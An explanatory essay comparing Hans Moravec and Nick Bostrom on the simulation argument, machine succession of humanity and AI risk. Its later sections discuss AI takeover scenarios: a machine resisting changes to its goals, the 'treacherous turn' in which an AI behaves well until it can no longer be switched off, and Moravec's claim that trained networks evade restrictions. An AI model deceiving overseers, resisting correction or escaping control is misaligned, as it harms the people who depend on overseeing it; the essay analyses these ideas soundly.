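A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate whole populations and the world around them. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec imagines intelligent machines turning the matter of the solar system into computers. He calculates that these could store 10^30 cities of a million people each, at one bit for every hundred atoms. If the machines spent even an infinitesimal share of their effort on the human past, they would replay all of history many times, in many variations. Moravec concludes that the present moment is "almost certainly" part of a replay.

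Moravec made the same argument to the writer Charles Platt, whose profile of him, *Superhumanism*, appeared in *Wired* in 1995. When Platt suggested that our reality could be a simulation, Moravec replied, "Of course." He argued that the robots would re-create us any number of times, while the original world exists at most once, so we are much more likely to be in a copy. He called the chance that things are as they seem "essentially negligible".

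But Moravec also told Platt that his picture of the future was at least 50% probable. If it is wrong and nobody ever builds the simulations, we are living in the original world. By his own estimate, the chance of that could be as high as 50%.

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), Moravec argues instead that a simulated person would have experiences whether or not anyone outside could make sense of the computer's output. In his view, what the computer's states represent depends on how an observer interprets them, and with a large enough lookup table an observer could read any world into any process, even the ticking of a clock. He concludes that every possible world is real to its inhabitants, and that a computer only lets outsiders see it. The magazine *Telepolis* had published an essay of his under the same title in June 1996.

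This weakens the argument Moravec gave Platt. If the worlds exist whether or not anyone runs them, the number of copies the robots make has no bearing on which one we are in. In the 1998 essay, Moravec stops counting copies and argues instead that we most likely live in the simplest world that could produce our minds.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail. He doesn't need pattern identity, since the simulated people only have to have experiences and need not be the same people as anyone who lived before. By a "posthuman" civilisation he means one that has acquired most of the technology that physical laws and resources allow. He argues that at least one of these must be true:

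1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations, which reproduce the mental history of humankind.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

The argument rests on a formula for the fraction of people who are simulated:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

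Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I is the average number each interested civilisation runs. Their product is the number of simulated histories for every real one.

If one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.01), one in 100 of those is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each interested civilisation runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000), then f_P × f_I × N_I = 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. For f_sim to be 1% with the same N_I, f_P × f_I would have to be about one in 100 million. The larger N_I is, the closer to zero f_P or f_I has to be for most people to live outside simulations.

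The formula assumes that simulated histories contain as many people, on average, as real ones. If the civilisations that died out early were far more populous than those that went on to run simulations, the true fraction would be lower. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a fix in 2011.

Bostrom then moves from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that you are. His "bland indifference principle" is that if a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be x. He compares this to a DNA sequence that x% of the population carries with no noticeable effects. Until you take a test, you should give yourself an x% chance of carrying it. The principle applies only to the question of which person you are, and doesn't imply that the three alternatives are equally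 likely.

Moravec assumed that our successors would survive and would want to re-create us. Bostrom allowed that either assumption might be false, so he could prove only that one of three things is true. Anyone who accepts Moravec's forecast rejects the first two alternatives and is left with the third. In the draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), Bostrom argued that a similarly optimistic belief, that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor-simulations, is false unless we are already simulated. He called this belief a "transhumanist dogma". In the 2003 paper, he recommended dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number.

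An objection to both Moravec and Bostrom is that if we are simulated, what we know about computers comes from simulated physics and may not hold in the world outside. Bostrom answers in the FAQ that if we are not simulated, the evidence is sound and the argument works, and if we are, the third alternative is true. The second half doesn't follow if the third alternative is a claim about almost everyone, because one simulated population would not establish that. But his answer does show that no one can use the objection to conclude that we are not simulated.

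### The cost of an ancestor-simulation

The retina estimate enters the argument when Bostrom works out whether N_I could be large. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 ops per brain, and prints a total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The inputs actually give 15 times as much:

10^11 × 50 × 3×10^7 × 10^14 = 1.5×10^34

The 2001 draft contains the same mistake and also gives the length of a year as only 3 million seconds. Bostrom corrected the length of the year and raised the printed totals tenfold to match, but did not redo the multiplication.

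The error does not affect the conclusion. Bostrom compares the computation required with the capacity of a planetary-mass computer, which Robert Bradbury roughly estimated could perform 10^42 operations per second.

| Ops per brain | Total printed in 2003 | Total recomputed | Histories per second on one such computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (retina estimate) | 10^33 | 1.5×10^34 | 67 million |
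| 10^17 (synapse estimate) | 10^36 | 1.5×10^37 | 67,000 |
| 10^21 (more than Carlsmith expected to be necessary) | | 1.5×10^41 | 7 |

Bostrom writes that one history would take less than a millionth of the machine's power for one second. The synapse estimate raises this to fifteen millionths, but a civilisation that built even one such machine could still run an enormous number of histories.

Bostrom cites *Mind Children* for the figure of 10^14, although Moravec later said the book gave 10^13. Using 10^13 would make the total 1.5×10^33, which is close to the printed figure, but this must be a coincidence because the upper end of the range is wrong by the same factor.

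The retina estimate also fits poorly with the paper's assumption about consciousness. Bostrom assumes only that copying the brain's processes in fine detail, "such as on the level of individual synapses", would produce experiences. Moravec's 10^14 is for programs that reproduce what large groups of neurons achieve without simulating individual synapses. To use it, Bostrom would need the stronger assumption that those programs are conscious too. The synapse estimate doesn't require that assumption, and his argument works just as well with it.

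None of these totals include the simulated world. Moravec told Platt that the robots would re-create our civilisation down to the atom. Bostrom's simulators only have to stop people from noticing anything wrong, so they can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail when someone looks. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is close to impossible, and Bostrom replies in the FAQ that a convincing simulation doesn't have to be complete.

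### Who thought of it first?

In *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation*, posted on the website Boing Boing in August 2007, Platt complained that Moravec had in the 1990s put forward "exactly the same concept" as Bostrom, including the point about many copies and one original. He said he wasn't accusing Bostrom of stealing it.

Bostrom's accounts of how he arrived at the simulation argument, one from 2008 and the other in the 2025 FAQ, are nearly identical, and neither mentions Moravec. His doctoral research was on how to reason about one's own place in the world, and he had separately been studying future technology. Combining the two left the argument "only one inferential step away". For a couple of years he tried a rudimentary version on colleagues during coffee breaks. While he was a lecturer at Yale, he realized how to make it rigorous on the way to the gym, and he wrote it up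 that evening.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum later discussed the 2008 account in the thread *How did Nick Bostrom come up with the “Simulation argument”?*. One suggested cryptomnesia, mistaking a forgotten memory for a new idea, since Bostrom knew Moravec's work well. Another thought it quite likely that Bostrom had never seen the *Wired* article. That commenter had searched one of Moravec's books for "simulation" and found no clear statement of the idea.

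The thread doesn't mention that *Pigs in Cyberspace* contained the idea three years before *Wired* printed it, which strengthens the case that Moravec had it first. It also doesn't mention that Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Moravec's book *Robot*, though only on how soon human-level machines might arrive. Moravec says in *Existence as Ascription* (1999) that he first presented his reasoning about minds in virtual worlds in chapter 7 of *Robot*. So Bostrom cited a book that discusses simulated existence, but this doesn't show that he had read Moravec's argument from the number of copies. Moravec clearly published that argument first, and there is no evidence that Bostrom took it from him. The formula, the indifference principle and the three alternatives are Bostrom's own.

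### Evolution as evidence that AI is feasible

Moravec had another reason to expect engineers to succeed. In the 1998 commentary by Hanson and others, he argued that evolution needed at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", failures included, to arrive at intelligence. It got there by small steps, each an advantage in itself. If blind trial and error was enough to make those steps, engineers could make them too, especially since they can "cheat by occasionally peeking at the biological answers". He estimated that information technology was repeating the evolution of the nervous system about ten million times as fast.

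Suppose that each of the 10^18 experiments was an animal that lived for a month and had an insect's brain, which Moravec put at 10^6 operations per second. Replaying them all would take about 2.6×10^30 operations, or nearly 40,000 years on the fastest computer of 2026. The argument therefore depends on engineers being far more efficient than evolution. Today's language models achieve this by learning from text written by minds that had already evolved, a shortcut that Moravec did not describe.

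Bostrom's 1998 paper draws a narrower conclusion from evolution. He argues that because humans surpassed other apes intellectually in a short time, evolution can't have built much specific knowledge into the parts of the brain responsible for the difference. This supported his hope that a machine could learn most of what it needed.

Bostrom returned to Moravec's broader argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), written with the researcher Carl Shulman, which names Moravec as one of the argument's proponents. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether our own existence biases the evidence. Only planets where intelligence evolved have observers to look back on the process, so every such observer will find that evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was.

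Moravec's own figure of 10^22 stars in the visible universe shows how large the bias could be. If each star had one suitable planet and intelligence evolved on one planet in 10^20, about a hundred planets would have intelligent beings. Those beings could count 10^18 experiments on their own planet and conclude that intelligence is fairly easy to produce. But including the planets where intelligence did not evolve, there would have been about 10^38 experiments for each success.

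Shulman and Bostrom conclude that other considerations can fully or partly overcome this objection. How far they do so depends on an unresolved dispute over whether your existence alone is evidence for theories on which observers are common. If it is, it favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily, which offsets the bias.

They also look for evidence we would not necessarily see just because we exist, such as the intelligence of octopuses and crows, which evolved separately from ours. Humans could have evolved even if those animals had stayed simple, so the animals' abilities are evidence that complex learning is not a fluke. But they are not evidence of how hard it was to evolve the first neurons, which all these animals inherited from a common ancestor, or of how hard the later steps were that only humans took.

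## Machines as humanity's successors: Moravec's welcome and Bostrom's warning

Moravec expected intelligent machines to replace humanity as the dominant form of life, and he welcomed the prospect, writing that what awaits us is "not oblivion". *Mind Children* opens with a passage, reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, that describes a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay about the project of making human beings extinct, begins with the same passage.

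He never set out his case as a formal argument, but his two books and his 1995 interview with Platt amount to this:

1. Intelligent machines will be humanity's children, by culture instead of by genes.
2. Competition will bring them into existence and later carry them beyond our control, whatever anyone would prefer.
3. They will keep something of what we value.
4. It is no tragedy for parents to be outlived by children who carry on what they cared about.

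If all four hold, machine successors are no more of a disaster than the next generation.

The first premise depends on what counts as inheritance. Moravec described evolution to Platt as "the selection and growth of information", passed from one generation to the next, and on that view genes are only one way of passing it on. In *Robot* (1999), he called the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and thought we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Some people still believe that children need not be biological. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told a table of AI researchers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having babies, because people could upload themselves instead. But cultural descent alone gives little reason to welcome a successor, since a computer virus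 also descends from its author in this way and nobody takes comfort in being outlived by one.

To support the second premise, Moravec compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". When Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love the boulder, Moravec replied that the market would give them a choice. They could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, then one with more intelligence. These answers don't fit together well. A household that buys the first robot is only choosing to have its house cleaned, and nobody gets to vote at any stage on whether machines should replace people.

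### Whose words are they?

Critics and admirers often quote Moravec's view from the *Wired* profile, where some of the best-known phrases are not his.

| Phrase in *Wired* | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Succession is "the best thing we could hope for" | The narration, summarising Moravec |
| "the robots will love us" | The introduction above the article |
| Robots should retain "many of our priorities and values" | The narration |
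| "We will be remembered as their ancestors" | The narration |
| "the takeover will be swift and painless" | Moravec, quoted |
| Robots will be "a continuation of us" | Moravec, quoted |

Elon University's archive of predictions lists the sentence about ancestors as a direct quotation from Moravec. Gwern says Moravec once wrote "the best thing we could hope for", citing both *Mind Children* and the profile. The narration is probably a fair summary of Moravec's mood, since he did tell Platt that he didn't consider the outcome a demise.

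The distinction matters most for the third premise. Moravec did say that the robots' goals and methods "will be imitations of ours", but he was describing the period when people still design and program them. He also said that a household robot would explain why you shouldn't do something you want to do "because it loves you", but again because somebody had programmed it that way. He promised much less about the later machines, which are no longer under our control. He told Platt that they will be curious about us in the way that people are curious about how life began, but that kind of curiosity doesn't imply that they will share our goals.

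### Laws for robot companies

Moravec had a plan to keep the machines obedient for a while. He expected companies to become fully automated, from assembly line to management, and people to live on a tax on these companies, much as pensioners already live on wealth that industry creates. The companies' programming would compel them to obey the law and pay the tax. If a malfunction produced a rogue company, law-abiding ones would suppress it "economically, or physically, if necessary", and built-in antitrust clauses would force any company that grew dangerously large to split up.

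Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that controlled them, and called this the most important thing humanity would ever do.

In Moravec's account, the plan fails after robot companies move some of their work into space, where minerals are plentiful and there are no rules about pollution or safety. One company goes bankrupt on Earth and leaves its research division running unsupervised. The result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines compete for matter and sunlight, mostly without fighting, since "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". They shrink their bodies to save material for better brains, spread outward, and eventually find a use for the Earth. Moravec said, "I don't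 think humanity will last long under these conditions."

So Moravec meant the laws to secure a comfortable retirement for humanity, and never expected them to prevent succession. His second premise also undermines his third. Once the machines are wild, competition determines which of their traits last, and Moravec gave no reason to think the values people had installed would survive.

### The 1998 paper on being replaced

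Bostrom asks in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, under the heading "The demand for superintelligence", whether people will choose to build superintelligence once they can. He answers "pretty confidently" that they will, because every step toward it is profitable, armies want it too, and there is no natural point at which "technophobes" could plausibly argue for stopping. He thinks political resistance becomes conceivable only around human level, when superintelligence might seem to threaten the supremacy or even the survival of the human species.

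Bostrom calls it "a contentious topic" whether programmers can arrange a superintelligence's motives to guarantee that it is obedient, or at least harmless. He argues that development will continue if policymakers can be sure that AI is safe, and may well continue even if they can't. Profit, curiosity, ideology and the desire for power may be too strong for a ban to succeed, he writes, and people may not regard "the gradual displacement of biological humans with machines as necessarily a bad outcome".

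That is exactly Moravec's position. Bostrom does not name him here, though he relies on him by name for the hardware estimate and the history of AI. Bostrom mentions such people only as a reason why a ban might fail, and does not say whether they are right.

The draft of December 1997 is blunter. There Bostrom writes of "artilects", short for artificial intellects, a term associated with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He mentions de Garis's prediction that a dispute over which species should dominate could end in a great war between "cosmists", who want to build such machines, and "terras", who don't. The later version drops the war and the vocabulary. Three smaller changes affect the argument:

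- The draft refers to dangers that artilects might pose to the continued existence of the human species. In the revision, superintelligence "might be seen to pose a threat".
- The draft has humans displaced by artilects. The revision has "biological humans" displaced by machines, which leaves room for humans who are not biological, and adds the word "necessarily" before "a bad outcome".
- The draft's conclusion asks for a guarantee of "perpetual obedience". The revised conclusion asks for a guarantee that the machines will never harm people, which an independent machine could also meet.

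All three changes make the paper slightly more favorable to machine successors, but the forecast barely changes. In the draft, Bostrom guesses that people will build superior intellects even with no guarantee, and in the revision he says they "probably" will. He neither welcomes nor condemns this. He shares the view behind Moravec's boulder metaphor, but not Moravec's cheerfulness about it.

### Intelligence without our values

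Bostrom took a side over the next few years. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human survival is not part of that definition. Intelligent machines built on Earth would also be Earth-originating intelligent life, so it might not be a catastrophe if they replaced humans and made good use of that life's potential.

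The paper's example of a badly programmed superintelligence shows why Bostrom doubted that they would. Someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person. The intelligent machine that survives does nothing except calculate.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) addresses Moravec's third premise more directly. Bostrom argued there that an artificial mind need not have anything like human motives. Its only goal might be to serve people, with no urge to rebel, or it might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and the mind might resist any attempt to change that goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he generalised this as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A paperclip-maker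 would be our cultural descendant in every sense Moravec specified, and people would have built it, programmed it and taught it everything it knew at the start.

The same book contains an answer to Moravec's argument about the robot-buying public. A machine with unfriendly goals that is clever enough to understand its position has a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it stops behaving well. Decades of satisfied customers would therefore be poor evidence that the next model is friendly, because a friendly robot and an unfriendly one waiting for its chance would produce the same record.

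A defender of Moravec can reply that orthogonality is only a thesis about what is possible. Moravec thought that values come from upbringing, not automatically from intelligence, and nobody brings up a machine by picking its goals at random. Today's language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is closer to a human upbringing than anything he described in 1988. This is a good reply, and it makes the paperclip-maker look less typical, but it is incomplete. A machine can learn what people value without coming to value it, as a good con artist does. The reply also covers only the upbringing, and Moravec's wild machines go on evolving long after that.

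### What competition leaves behind

Moravec thought that competition would improve the machines. He told Platt that "almost everything that happens is meaningful" in the sphere of machine thought expanding toward Earth, because competition has eliminated all the activity of dead matter. Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* starts from the same point and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

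Bostrom describes two ways machine succession could go wrong. In the first, uploads and AIs hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules that do it better, until the most competitive arrangement is a network of modules with no conscious minds. In the second, the competitors stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, music and play may have evolved partly as displays of fitness that were hard to fake. If future minds can prove their quality by letting an auditor inspect their records, they have no competitive reason to joke, make music or play.

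A small advantage in growth can eventually give one group nearly all the wealth. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its income on friendship and music and grows by 9%. After 500 years, the first group owns about 99% of the total.

The second group is still vastly richer than when it began, so someone who shares Moravec's view could ask what the harm is. The harm comes when growth slows, because one group's gain is then increasingly another's loss, and the group with 99% is better placed to take the rest. Bostrom had pointed out in 1998 that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. Nothing travels faster than light, so expansion into space can increase resources only in proportion to the cube of elapsed time.

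*Superintelligence* returns to the first of these futures and describes a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to benefit, "a Disneyland without children". This is Bostrom's strongest objection to Moravec because it holds even if Moravec is right about nearly everything else. The machines could descend from us and flourish, and might even take over painlessly, but if they experience nothing, humanity will have been replaced by machines that cannot benefit from their own success.

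Moravec could have replied that a civilisation without minds is impossible, because an observer can read minds into any process, as he argued in his 1998 essay on simulation. But on that view a ticking clock contains as many minds as the machine civilisation does, so Moravec loses his reason for preferring a universe full of machine successors to one full of clocks.

A more ordinary reply is that competition produced consciousness, love and music once, so it may well produce them again, or something better. That is possible, but biological evolution is weak evidence about competition among machines, because each animal had to carry a whole mind in its own skull and could not rent a better module when it needed one.

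Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government or a machine. It could tax activity that wins competitions but has no value in itself, and subsidise what we value. Moravec's company laws serve some of the same purposes, but their antitrust clauses break up concentrations of power, whereas Bostrom needs one power that nobody can escape, including bankrupt companies in the asteroid belt. *Existential Risks* had already listed the danger that a repressive singleton might last for ever.

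### Bostrom's own hopes for digital minds

Bostrom is not defending the human species as it is. Public Seminar (2026) notes that he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, the year his paper came out, and that his concept of existential risk covers threats to humankind's potential to develop into something posthuman. Under that concept, it would be a catastrophe if people lived comfortably for ever but never became posthuman. Moravec expressed the same thought more rudely when he complained to Platt about "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

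Carl Shulman and Bostrom went further in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, run faster than brains and live on fewer resources. Their designers might also give them much longer and more intense happiness than people can have. The same resources might therefore produce far more wellbeing in machines than in us.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the future's resources: everything for humans, everything for such machines, or 99.99% for the machines and 0.01% for humans. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing loses almost nothing by choosing the third over the second. The third is also good for humans, because if civilisation became a billion times as rich, their 0.01% would be 100,000 times everything people own today.

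Under this division, nearly all future minds are machines, as Moravec wanted, and humans keep a small share that still leaves them rich. The arrangement depends on someone being able to protect that 0.01%, which brings back the problem of control.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence we build might not be the first. Older civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god might already have established norms for such minds. He argues that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, and that insisting on human values above all else could be arrogant. Here he comes closer to Moravec than anywhere else, since both think that the interests of our species should not always come first. But Moravec was content to let the machines work out their own conduct, while Bostrom wants their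 makers to design them to respect such norms from the start.

### What each man says now

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* surprised readers who knew him for his warnings. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, the condition being old age. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as

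(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%.

That figure compares building superintelligence at once with never building it, but a delay that makes it safer can be better than either. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk today were 20%, waiting a year would save more of the people now alive than it lost if that year's safety work reduced the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

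In *Astronomical Waste*, from 2003, Bostrom had calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point. The new paper reaches a different result because it counts only people who are already alive, rather than everyone who might ever live. Bostrom presents it as one perspective, not his final verdict. It is also the perspective least favorable to Moravec, because it gives no weight to machine successors. Even if they thrived, the death of everyone now alive would count as a total loss.

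Bostrom and Moravec are closer on who should own the machines. In a 2025 paper on what he calls open global investment, Bostrom proposes that companies develop advanced AI under government rules, with shares open to investors around the world. Moravec wanted to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension. Under either plan, the public would live on income from the machines for as long as the companies obeyed the law.

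Moravec's views on succession come from the same 2026 interview in which he admitted misjudging neural networks. Handley (2026) reports in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* that Moravec agreed to see the interviewer, a *New York Magazine* journalist, after his wife intervened. Moravec is retired and has myasthenia gravis, which severely weakens the muscles. He spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT, which he calls his artificial friend.

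According to 虎嗅网, Moravec formed his picture of a gentle handover from parents to children when he still believed that programmers would write every detail of the machines' motives. But neural networks are trained on data, and nobody writes their motives line by line. Moravec now says that the way these networks get around restrictions already shows that such control won't work very well, and that we will have to make way for them regardless. Gwern had wanted to ask him whether internal laws for robot companies still looked like a plausible way to align AI, and these remarks come close to answering no.

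So Moravec has given up much of his support for the third premise but kept the conclusion. He is now more pessimistic about control than Bostrom was in 1998, when Bostrom treated the question as contentious. The comparison with children was comforting because the children would be recognisably ours, and without that he needs another reason to be calm.

His reason, that no species lasts for ever, predates the interview. According to 虎嗅网, he remembers thinking it during a debate in Germany with Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum told the audience, which was on his side, that Moravec was talking about the genocide of biological humans. Moravec's reason is true but does not answer Weizenbaum, because no person lasts for ever either, and it still matters a great deal how each one dies and whether somebody else caused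 it.
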